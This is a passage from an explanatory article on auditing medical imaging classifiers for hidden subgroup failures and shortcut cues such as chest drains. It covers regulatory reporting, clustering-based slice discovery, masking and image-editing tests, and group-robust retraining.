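A finished list also goes out of date. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that new treatments can leave new marks on images and that new diseases can appear. A list written in 2019 would have had no entry for COVID-19. Hospitals also replace their scanners, and the mix of patients changes. Its maintainers must keep revising the list, and each revision means relabelling old test images or collecting new ones.

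### What regulators require and what companies report

Guidelines for researchers increasingly call for subgroup results. Bissoto and colleagues cite TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard for medical prediction models, as emphasizing subgroup analysis, and FUTURE-AI and PROBAST+AI as emphasizing checks for bias. These guidelines influence what researchers publish but do not determine which products reach the market.

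In the United States, that decision belongs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its rules for AI software that helps pathologists examine tissue slides come close to requiring schema completion. According to Homeyer and colleagues, the FDA expects developers to divide their test data by features such as medical characteristics, patient demographics and scanning equipment, so that they can score each subset separately. The rules do not specify how large or varied the subsets must be.

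The FDA's recommendations for AI devices in general are not binding. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model for users. An FDA agenda places the final version on its "B-list", the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance remains on the agency's programme for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA (2026) was still at an earlier stage with devices that use generative AI in August 2026, when it asked for comments on a discussion paper that covers testing before sale.

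The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not list the subgroups a developer must test, and neither did the 2021 proposal. Homeyer and colleagues describe the proposal, which classed AI diagnostic software as high-risk and required test data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The final text requires data to be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible". The Act's original timetable gave makers of AI medical devices until August 2027 to comply.

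Public reporting is still sparse. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023. It found published demographic information about study patients for only 4.5% of them, and any published assessment of bias for 8.7%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that the sex or racial make-up of the data was reported for 45.8% of 168 devices authorised in 2024. The two reviews may have counted differently, so the higher figure does not prove that reporting improved sharply. The number of women in a test set also does not show how well the device worked for them.

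Walston and colleagues found that 77 of 545 published studies of commercial radiology products (14%) reported both the model's performance by sex, age or race and the number of patients in each group. Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-funded studies were significantly more likely to report performance by subgroup. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product approved in Japan whose documents gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity. The documents for three products, 15% of those reviewed, gave results by equipment manufacturer. One of these products, a system for finding lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on one manufacturer's scanners and 69% on another's.

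Companies may have given regulators more information than they made public, so these figures do not measure how many products have undergone subgroup testing. The figures also mostly concern demographic groups, and do not measure how many companies have tested their software on clinical subgroups where researchers have already found failures, such as untreated collapsed lungs and subtle fractures.

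## Subgroup audits: recorded groups and groups found by clustering

Hospitals already record each patient's age and sex, and often their race and the X-ray view. A developer can therefore run a basic audit by grouping the test images by each attribute and comparing the model's scores across groups, without asking a radiologist to label anything.

### Auditing by recorded attributes

Bissoto and colleagues ran such an audit on an expanded version of Stanford's CheXpert collection, which has 223,228 chest X-rays and unusually full records. They trained a network on 178,684 images to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281. The table shows some of the 17 recorded groups they compared.

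| Group | Images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 22,281 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Men | 13,134 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Women | 9,127 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Aged 0–60 | 10,032 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Aged over 60 | 12,229 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| White patients | 12,635 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Black patients | 1,164 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
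| Beam from behind | 2,960 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Beam from the front | 16,032 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Accuracy across the recorded groups ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. The direction of the beam affected accuracy more than sex did, because the heart looks larger when the beam enters from the front. But accuracy is a weak measure here. The first row implies that about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a program that flagged nobody would have been right about 85% of the time.

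Checking one attribute at a time can miss a failure in a combination of attributes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so separate audits by sex and by race find no disparity. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for making models fairer often equalize results for single attributes but leave substantial gaps for combinations.

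Checking every combination of attributes is impractical, because 20 yes-or-no attributes already give about 3.5 billion groups if a group can be defined by any number of them. Kearns and colleagues prove that no faster search is likely to work in every case. They treat the audit as a problem of predicting which patients the model flags. Suppose a model flags half of all patients, but 80% of those in a group that makes up a fifth of the total. It then flags 42.5% of everyone else. Predicting that the model flags everyone in the group and no one outside it is right 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 57.5% = 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

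Any group that the model treats differently gives a rule that predicts the model's decisions, and any such rule identifies such a group, so finding one is about as hard as finding the other. Computer scientists have good reasons to believe that no fast algorithm can always find these rules, even ones as simple as "female and over 60 and a smoker", and therefore that no fast audit can guarantee finding the groups. The difficulty is computation rather than data, because the number of patients needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning algorithms often find good rules in practice. Kearns and colleagues, for example, used linear regression to audit a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

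In medicine, a search guided by their measure could easily miss a rare and dangerous subclass. The measure multiplies the size of the gap by the group's share of the population, so that tiny groups are not flagged by chance. If it were applied to sensitivity, the subtle hip fractures, which made up 6% of cases and had a sensitivity 8.1 points below the overall figure, would score about 0.5 points, the same as a one-point gap affecting half of all patients.

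No search of this kind can find a cue that nobody recorded, such as the drains in ChestX-ray14.

### Clustering the network's own features

Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, looks for groups in the images themselves. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version in 2020, alongside their manual audits:

1. Take all the test images in one labelled class, such as pneumothorax, and run them through the network. Just before its final output, the network reduces each image to a list of numbers, known as its features.
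2. Group the images with an algorithm called k-means. It places k centres among the lists, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. Do this for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each time, pick the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the four resulting pairs, keep the one whose centres are furthest apart.

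For pneumothorax, the clustering algorithm had no drain labels, yet 84% of the images in its low-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. It also did fairly well on the everyday pictures in CIFAR-100, where bears made up 36% of the high-error cluster of carnivores and 6% of the low-error one.

Clustering failed on the limb and joint X-rays. Metal implants made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. Worn joints, the model's weakest subclass, made up 12% and 8%, although they were 43% of the abnormal cases. Most of them must therefore have been in clusters that the algorithm discarded. Even the test with drains, where clustering succeeded, was easier than a real audit because the team already knew what to look for. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that it "remains to be seen" whether such clusters are useful in practice.

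In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used a more refined version to investigate why chest X-ray models in earlier studies had performed differently for men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. One of those studies had ruled out breast shadows as the reason, but other biological differences remained possible.

The team clustered patients with a disease separately from those without it. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the model's probability and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A healthy patient given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the total, while a sick patient given the same probability adds 0.01. Unlike accuracy, this score does not depend on a threshold.

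For pneumothorax, the best and worst clusters differed in how many images showed drains. The model gave higher probabilities to images with drains, for both sexes and whether or not the lung had collapsed. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain, so a model that treated drains as a sign of disease would raise more false alarms for men. On a test set with the natural mix of drains, the AUCs for men and women differed significantly (p < 0.001). When the team made drains equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1).

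Olesen and colleagues conclude that reliance on drains caused much of the sex gap. That is plausible, but a difference can lose statistical significance without disappearing, and the clusters also differed in which other diseases the patients had. The study shows that an ordinary audit can mislead even when it finds a real gap. After an audit by sex, a developer might have collected more images of one sex, which would not have addressed the reliance on drains.

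The same method suggested that heart monitor cables were a new cue for atelectasis, in which part of a lung deflates. The team noticed the cables when looking at the best and worst clusters, then labelled 100 images from each cluster.

| Patients | Cables in the worst cluster | Cables in the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

This is the pattern one would expect from a model that treats cables as a sign of disease. The team needed only 400 labels to find it because clustering had narrowed the search. But the labellers were not medical experts, and patients on a heart monitor may look sicker in other ways.

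### How Domino forms groups

Clustering on a network's own features may miss a cause of failure, because training encourages the network to discard details that do not help its predictions. *Domino* (2022) instead describes each image using a separate model, such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. It then combines this description with the predictions of the model under audit.

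Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, simplified the method for medical images. CLIP turns each image x into a list of numbers z(x), called an embedding, in which similar images get similar lists, and a standard statistical technique shortens the list. The audited model supplies its prediction ŷ(x). A mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups, is then fitted to make this quantity as large as possible:

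ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(z(xᵢ) | Sⱼ) · P(ŷ(xᵢ) | Sⱼ)^γ

The outer sum runs over the images and the inner one over the groups. The terms are:

- P(Sⱼ), the share of all images that belong to group j.
- P(z(xᵢ) | Sⱼ), how typical the embedding of image i is of group j. Each group has a centre and a spread, and images near the centre are more typical.
- P(ŷ(xᵢ) | Sⱼ), how typical the model's prediction for that image is of group j.
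- γ, the weight on predictions relative to appearance.

The choice of γ can change which group an image is judged more likely to belong to. Suppose two groups are equally large, and an image's appearance makes group 2 ten times as likely as group 1. The model flags 90% of the images in group 1 and 60% of those in group 2, and it has flagged this one. With γ = 1, the odds in favour of group 1 are (0.9/0.6) / 10 = 0.15, so the image has a 13% chance of belonging there. With γ = 10, the odds are (0.9/0.6)¹⁰ / 10, or about 5.8, and the chance rises to 85% because the prediction now outweighs the appearance.

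The original Domino also used each image's true label. Bissoto and colleagues left the label out so that a hospital could assign new patients to groups before knowing their diagnoses. They raised γ as long as doing so widened the gap between the best and worst groups without making the groups much less uniform in known attributes. This gave γ = 10 for chest X-rays and γ = 50 for photographs of skin lesions.

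### What the discovered groups contained

Nobody knows the true hidden groups in a real collection, so the team began by creating some. They added bright vertical lines to some X-rays and a hospital tag to the corner of others. Each mark appeared on 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of those without. The researchers treated the lines as recorded and the tag as hidden. An audit by the lines alone found a gap but missed a much larger one from the tag. Without information about either mark, Domino separated all four combinations (lines, tag, both, neither), and the model's accuracy on Domino's groups matched its accuracy on the true ones. This was a useful but easy sanity check, since the marks were conspicuous and strongly correlated with the label.

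Bissoto and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the real X-rays. They fitted 15 groups on the validation set and assigned the test images to them, so the groups could not simply reflect the model's chance mistakes on the test set. The groups ranged from 223 to 4,354 images.

| Measure | Recorded groups | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |
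| AUC | 0.82–0.91 | 0.67–0.89 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 10–24% | 8–61% |

Accuracy differed significantly from that of the remaining images in 11 of the 15 discovered groups, compared with 8 of the 17 recorded ones. To describe the groups, the team checked which recorded attributes were unusually common in each. The X-ray's view and the presence of medical devices explained more than age, sex or race did. Some of the results were:

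| Group | Description | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Flagged by the model | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Flagged by the model, pacemakers, beam from behind | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9 | Women, flagged by the model, medical devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A6 | Unknown | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
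| A7 | Beam from behind, otherwise unknown | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Group A5, which has the lowest accuracy (0.61), is less of a discovery than it appears. The model flagged about 98% of the group's images, sick and healthy alike, so the group's accuracy is roughly the share of flagged patients who had an enlarged heart. The model's overall sensitivity and specificity imply that this share was about 58% across the whole test set, so any large set of flagged images would have shown a similar accuracy. Without A5, the discovered groups range from 0.76 to 0.92, only slightly wider than the range for the recorded groups.

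The same thing may explain the most dramatic result in the 2025 paper, a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions on which the model was only 5% accurate. With γ = 50, the method probably grouped together lesions that the model had wrongly flagged as malignant.

Other groups look more informative. In A0, for example, the model found only about 10% of enlarged hearts, plus or minus about ten percentage points. A hospital would want to know about this low detection rate even though the estimate is uncertain and the group's lower AUC was not statistically significant. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a specialist instead of relying on the model.

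Several groups had no clear explanation. A6 had no strong link to any recorded attribute. A1 and A13 both consisted of side-view images and had similar profiles, but their accuracy differed by six points. The team recommends that experts examine the images in such groups and points out that a hospital can watch a weak group closely even if nobody knows what its images have in common.

The researchers saw many pacemakers in the A10 images and suspected that the model was using them as a cue. Pacemakers are common in people with heart disease but do not show that the heart is enlarged. The group's AUC was 0.87, about the same as the overall figure, so the model ranked these patients about as well as any others. It could still be relying on pacemakers, because a cue shared by most of a group raises scores across the group and barely changes their order. The higher scores would instead produce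 false positives, which is consistent with A10's specificity of only 0.76.

The team then retrained the model, giving extra weight to whichever group it performed worse on, A10 or everyone else. Another project had marked pacemakers in 200 of the test images. On these, balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. If half of the 200 patients had an enlarged heart, that is about six more correct answers. The team gives no confidence interval. The retraining used no pacemaker labels, only membership of a group that contained many pacemakers.

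The choice of embedding also affects which groups appear. When the team replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images and text, the gaps were about as large, but four of the 15 groups were linked to lung diseases, compared with none before. One new group consisted of older patients, in whom the model detected only 17% of enlarged hearts.

### Missing records and image quality

Some hospitals' imaging systems don't store even age or sex. *Beyond Metadata* describes a method called CAPRA, which estimates the missing attributes from the image. It trains a separate predictor for each one, such as age band, sex, view or image quality, then corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of patients whose records are complete. It also gives each estimate a reliability score:

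r = 1 − H / log n

Here n is the number of possible values and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A prediction of "90% male" scores 0.53, and "50% male" scores 0. CAPRA gives less weight to unreliable estimates, so guesses don't count as much as recorded values.

On photographs of the retina, CAPRA's groups matched the true ones for 83% of images, compared with 37% for a method that clusters maps of the image regions a network relies on. On chest X-rays, CAPRA matched 71% and the other method 84%. Complete records for 2–5% of patients were enough to give most of the benefit. The attribute with the largest gap was age for retinas and the lesion's place on the body for skin. CAPRA makes its groups easy to describe by limiting them to attributes that someone listed in advance, so it would not have found the drains.

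*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, from the imaging company AZmed, instead ignores what the picture shows. It breaks each X-ray into patterns of brightness, from coarse to fine, and records the strength of the pattern at each scale as a profile. A blurred image has little fine pattern, and a noisy one has a lot. The method then clusters images with similarly shaped profiles.

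On X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a model for detecting fluid around the lungs had AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863 for groups defined by age, sex and view. The worst group found by the new method had an AUC of 0.645. That group appears to be all the clusters of fewer than ten images pooled together, since its AUC matches the one reported for that pool. These X-rays may have nothing in common except being unusual. Unusual images were not always harder for the model. In a Spanish collection, it did better than average on the pooled images for two of the three diseases, and on images from the hospital that supplied the training data, it did about as well on the pooled images as on the rest. The method can flag an image as unlike most others, but it gives a radiologist little to describe.

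Finding a well-defined group on which a model performs poorly does not reveal which cue the model used. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) try to identify the cue by clustering images according to the regions the model relies on. They compare the audited model with one trained to recognise a suspected attribute, such as sex, and one trained on balanced data. If the audited model and the attribute model rely on the same regions, beyond what the balanced model explains, those regions may contain the cue.

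The team tested this on chest X-rays chosen so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men in the training set had fluid around the lungs. The suspicious regions clustered around the breast shadow and the area below the lungs. The method requires an auditor to name the suspected attribute first, and this test used a bias the researchers had created.

### False alarms and misread groups

Comparing many groups can produce false alarms, and the risk is greater when an algorithm uses the model's errors to form the groups. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model fails completely on the group made up of the people it got wrong.

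Researchers have three main protections. They can form the groups on one set of patients and measure performance on another, as Bissoto and colleagues did. They can also tighten the significance threshold, as Seah and colleagues did. Bissoto and colleagues did so when testing performance, and used a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, when describing the groups. That procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

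p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 · k / m,

and accepts the first k results. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should then be false, which is acceptable when the aim is to generate ideas for checking.

The remaining protection is to compare the groups with random ones. Dividing the 22,281 test images at random into 15 equal groups would typically give accuracies from about 0.855 to 0.885, so the gaps that Bissoto and colleagues found are much too large to be chance. The AZmed team compared its clusters with random groups of the same sizes and the same mix of sick and healthy patients. The clusters' AUCs varied more than those of the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much.

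Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, clustered photographs of skin lesions by appearance and found that the model's Brier score was generally worse in clusters with more cancer. They interpret this as lower reliability on severe cases, but the gap could also arise because the Brier score depends heavily on how common the disease is. A model that gave everyone in a cluster the same probability, equal to the cluster's cancer rate q, would score q(1 − q). The table compares q(1 − q) with the actual scores, leaving out a cluster with no cancer.

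| Share malignant | Model's Brier score | q(1 − q) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.82 |
| 13.7% | 0.109 | 0.118 | 0.76 |
| 18.6% | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.62 |
| 27.3% | 0.176 | 0.198 | 0.75 |
| 36.4% | 0.226 | 0.231 | 0.61 |
| 66.4% | 0.196 | 0.223 | 0.73 |

The two middle columns are close in every row, so most of the variation in the Brier score comes from how common cancer was in each cluster. Judged by AUC, different clusters look weak, namely those with 18.6% and 36.4% malignant lesions. Olesen and colleagues avoided the effect of prevalence by clustering sick and healthy patients separately.

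People can also misread a group. Most early evaluations of slice discovery checked whether the images in a group looked alike, but not whether the model did worse on that kind of image. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computing students and a model that recognised objects in everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images and described the kind of picture the model seemed to fail on. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its average for the object. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

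| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another discovery method | 49% |
| Random sample of the model's errors | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than the random errors. A description that fitted most of a group's images was no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the groups from the two algorithms. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups.

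This is probably because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses broccoli in 30% of the photographs that contain it, and the rate is the same when the broccoli is on pizza. If an algorithm picks out 20 pizza photographs in which the model missed the broccoli, that group will have a 100% error rate, and anyone looking at it is likely to conclude that pizza causes the errors. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend testing every description on new images, including ones that might contradict it.

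Radiologists might do better than these students because they know which features of an X-ray matter, or worse because X-rays differ in subtler ways than pictures of pizza do. In medicine, collecting new images that fit a description usually means paying an expert to label them, so clustering reduces the work of schema completion but doesn't eliminate it.

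## Testing whether the cue causes the gap, and whether retraining closes it

A model can do worse on collapsed lungs without a drain even if it doesn't use drains as a cue. Doctors often leave small collapses to heal without one, and small collapses are hard to see. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, call this inherent hardness and define it as the lowest error any model could achieve on the worst subclass. They contrast it with dataset imbalance, where a model could do better on a subclass but ordinary training gives it too little weight because it is rare.

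The ideal test would compare two X-rays of the same lung at the same moment, one with a drain and one without. The model's predicted probability should change if the model relies on drains, and stay about the same if undrained cases are simply harder. No hospital can take such a pair of images, so researchers have found several substitutes.

### Hiding part of the image

In a masking test, researchers black out a region of the image and check whether the model still works. If a lung disease detector scores well on X-rays with the lungs blacked out, something else in the picture must predict the label.

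In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tried this on 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They prepared five versions of each X-ray: the whole image, two with the lungs removed, and two with only the lungs left. In each pair, one version was cut along the outline of the lungs and the other along a rectangle around them. The team trained networks on each version and tested them on all five.

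For fluid around the lungs, the networks trained on whole images had an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were removed and 0.47, about chance, when only the lungs remained. The low score may be partly due to the masking, because fluid tends to collect at the edge of the lung, where a tight outline can cut it off. When the team kept the whole rectangle around the lungs, the AUC was 0.91. The networks also had not been trained on X-rays with black backgrounds, which may have lowered the score further.

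Networks trained on images with the rectangle removed scored at least 0.85 for fluid and 0.74 for pneumonia on images with the same area missing. A radiology resident with five years' experience read 75 images, 15 from each of the five versions. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of disease, and the resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart that was still in view. The networks were therefore using information that a radiologist would not. However, only one resident read the images, and that resident also found some of the whole images difficult.

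Masking can also fail to reveal that a model relies on a misleading cue. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. On a collection of 1,345 eye photographs, networks trained and tested without the disc scored close to chance (AUC 0.58 when the mask followed the disc's outline, 0.44 when it was a rectangle), while networks that saw only the disc scored 0.78, as one would hope if the disc holds the useful information. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks were responding to the size of the visible area, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. Masking everything outside the diagnostic region also leaves in place any cue inside it, such as a chest drain, which usually crosses the lung.

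### Editing the image

Editing comes closer to the ideal comparison because it changes one feature and keeps most of the others. For *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on 487,680 chest X-rays and their descriptions. To edit an X-ray, the generator adds noise and then removes it in small steps, guided by a text prompt such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal result.

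The generator had learned the same association as the classifiers, so when the team used an earlier editing method to erase a collapsed lung, the drain could vanish too. The team therefore gave the program two outlines, one around the area to change and one around the drain, and the program restored the drain after every step.

Only 1% of images in the collection the team used showed a drain without a collapsed lung, and the test set had 16 such images. Editing X-rays produced about 630 more. They ran a similar test on COVID-19 models, erasing the signs of disease from 2,774 X-rays but leaving the marks that identified their source.

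| Model | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, ordinary training | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, sturdier model | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19, sick and healthy from separate sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, sick and healthy from one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The more robust models serve as controls, because they should also have failed if the editing had left traces of disease or strange artefacts. For collapsed lungs, the more robust model was trained on a different dataset and was also taught to outline both the collapse and the drain. It wrongly flagged about 18% of the edited images, while the ordinary model flagged 82%, so poor editing is unlikely to explain most of the failure.

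This is the clearest evidence that a classifier can treat a drain as a collapsed lung, but it concerns only false alarms. Every edited image came from a healthy patient, so a model that never reported a collapsed lung would have scored 100%. To test whether a classifier misses untreated patients, researchers would have to erase the drain from images that show a collapsed lung.

### Comparing patients with similar histories

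Matching changes which cases are compared without altering the images. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used matching to test how much a model's score depends on what a doctor would already know. They trained text models to predict the findings on a patient's next X-ray from the discharge summaries of earlier hospital stays. Using only this text, the models reached an AUC of 0.71 for collapsed lungs and 0.75 for fluid.

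The team then paired each patient who had a finding with one who did not but whose history implied almost the same risk. Inferring the history from the image can't help a model tell such a pair apart. The image model's AUC fell significantly for all 13 findings, and for collapsed lungs it fell from 0.879 to 0.722.

Reweighting breaks the same link but keeps all the patients. Let y be whether a patient has the finding and c the risk implied by the history. Each patient counts with weight

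w = P(y) / P(y | c).

Suppose 10% of all patients have a collapsed lung. Among those whose history implies a 40% risk, each sick patient gets a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and each healthy patient gets 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The weighted rate in this group is 10%, as in every other group, so the history no longer predicts the label. With this weighting, the model's AUC again fell for all 13 findings, but the drop was smaller and significant for only six.

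The difficulty objection also applies here. Matching keeps nearly all the sick patients and selects healthy ones with worrying histories, whose X-rays may look abnormal for other reasons. Wang and colleagues accept that such patients may be harder to classify, and the milder result from reweighting suggests that these patients account for a good part of the drop, although errors in the estimated risks could also have weakened the reweighting. Matching gives stronger evidence when the matched variable has little to do with how visible the disease is. The hip fracture model, which fell to chance once its developers matched patients on scanner and department, is therefore a stronger case.

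### Varying what the model encodes

Age is an awkward attribute to test, because it affects both the image and the real risk of disease. A model that uses age is not necessarily wrong to do so. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore count the use of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Their test has five steps:

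1. Add a second output to the network that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features as the diagnosis.
2. During training, multiply the age output's influence on those features by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features carry more information about age, and a negative one removes it.
3. Freeze the features, train a new age predictor on them, and record its average error in years. A larger error means that the features contain less about age.
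4. Measure how steeply the model's sensitivity and false alarm rate change with age. The steeper the change, the less fair the model.
5. Repeat with 25 factors and five training runs for each, then correlate the age error with unfairness across the 125 models.

A negative correlation means models with less information about age are fairer, which suggests a shortcut. To check the method, the team removed some training images to make two more datasets for detecting fluid around the lungs. Patients with fluid were 11 years older on average than those without in one dataset, and roughly the same age in the other.

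| Task and training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, 11-year age gap | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Fluid, ages matched | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, photographs of skin | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The test gave the expected results on the altered data. It also showed that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it. Among models whose features predicted age to within about nine years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the matched data, and by 47% after training on the data with the age gap. Many audits test only whether a model encodes the attribute, which would not have distinguished these models.

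The acne classifier showed warning signs of an age shortcut. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the features strongly encoded age, and performance changed by up to 53% per decade. But the correlation (−0.18) was not significant, so Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the main cause. They suggest other explanations, such as acne looking different in older people. However, −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they count as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so the acne result does not rule out a shortcut.

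The method needs a label for the attribute, so an auditor could apply it to chest drains only after someone had labelled them. It detects a shortcut but does not measure how much of the gap the shortcut causes.

### Training for the worst group

Retraining can be a test as well as a repair. If a new model trained on the same images closes the gap, the cases without a drain were not too hard to detect. That doesn't prove the old model relied on the drain, since giving more weight to a rare group also helps when rarity is the only problem. If the gap remains, the images may be too hard, the labels too poor or the examples too few.

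The standard method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Instead of minimising the average loss over all images, it divides the training images into m groups, computes the average loss Lᵍ in each, and minimises the largest:

L_worst = max(L¹, L², …, Lᵐ).

Suppose 80% of collapsed lungs in the training data have drains, and training could end with either of two models:

| Model | Loss with drains | Loss without drains | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
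|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training selects A, and group DRO selects B. If 0.40 is the lowest loss any model can reach on cases without drains, reducing B's loss on cases with drains would not improve the group DRO objective, which depends only on the larger of the two groups' losses.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) found that the method often fails with large networks unless developers limit how closely the networks fit the training data. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so being male was a cue for dark hair. The table gives each model's accuracy on new photographs, on average and in the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and sex.

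| Training | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, both networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, so the loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had nothing left to improve. Both still did poorly on new photographs of the rarest group. A strong penalty or an early stop prevents a perfect fit, and the choice of objective then matters. The rise from 41% to 88% also shows that the worst group was not inherently hard. Average accuracy fell by about three points in exchange.

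In medical data, a group can have a high loss because its labels are wrong. If many of the drain-free images labelled "pneumothorax" in ChestX-ray14 do not show one, as one reading of the published figures suggests, group DRO would push a network to reproduce those mistakes. A developer would therefore need to check the labels before retraining with group DRO.

### Retraining without group labels

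Group DRO also requires someone to label the groups in the training data. Sohoni and colleagues developed GEORGE, a method that estimates these labels. It trains an ordinary network, clusters the images in each class by the network's internal features, and retrains with the clusters as groups. Standard clustering tended to miss small clusters, which were often the rare subclasses that mattered most, so the team split the data more finely and filtered out clusters that looked spurious.

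A large accuracy gap between two subclasses means that the network's features separate them to some extent, because the network would have to treat them alike if their features were identical. Clustering those features should therefore help to find the subclasses. On four image collections, GEORGE cut the error on the worst subclass by 22% on average, while group DRO with the true subclass labels cut it by 51%. With those reductions, an error rate of 40% would fall to about 31% using GEORGE's estimated groups and 20% using the true labels. The gain can be even smaller when a cluster only partly matches the cue, as in the retraining on the pacemaker-heavy group of X-rays.

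Another approach is to train several models that fit the labelled data equally well and let a person choose. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, who use the chest drain as an example, call their version DivDis. It resembles Armstrong's proposal for a classifier that presents its developers with both possible rules. The network has a shared body and two or more outputs, called heads. Training minimises

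Σ loss(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σ R(fᵢ).

The first term makes each head fᵢ fit the labelled images. The second is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on a separate, unlabelled set, which measures how well one head's output predicts the other's. The last term stops a head from making the same prediction for every unlabelled image. The λs set the terms' weights.

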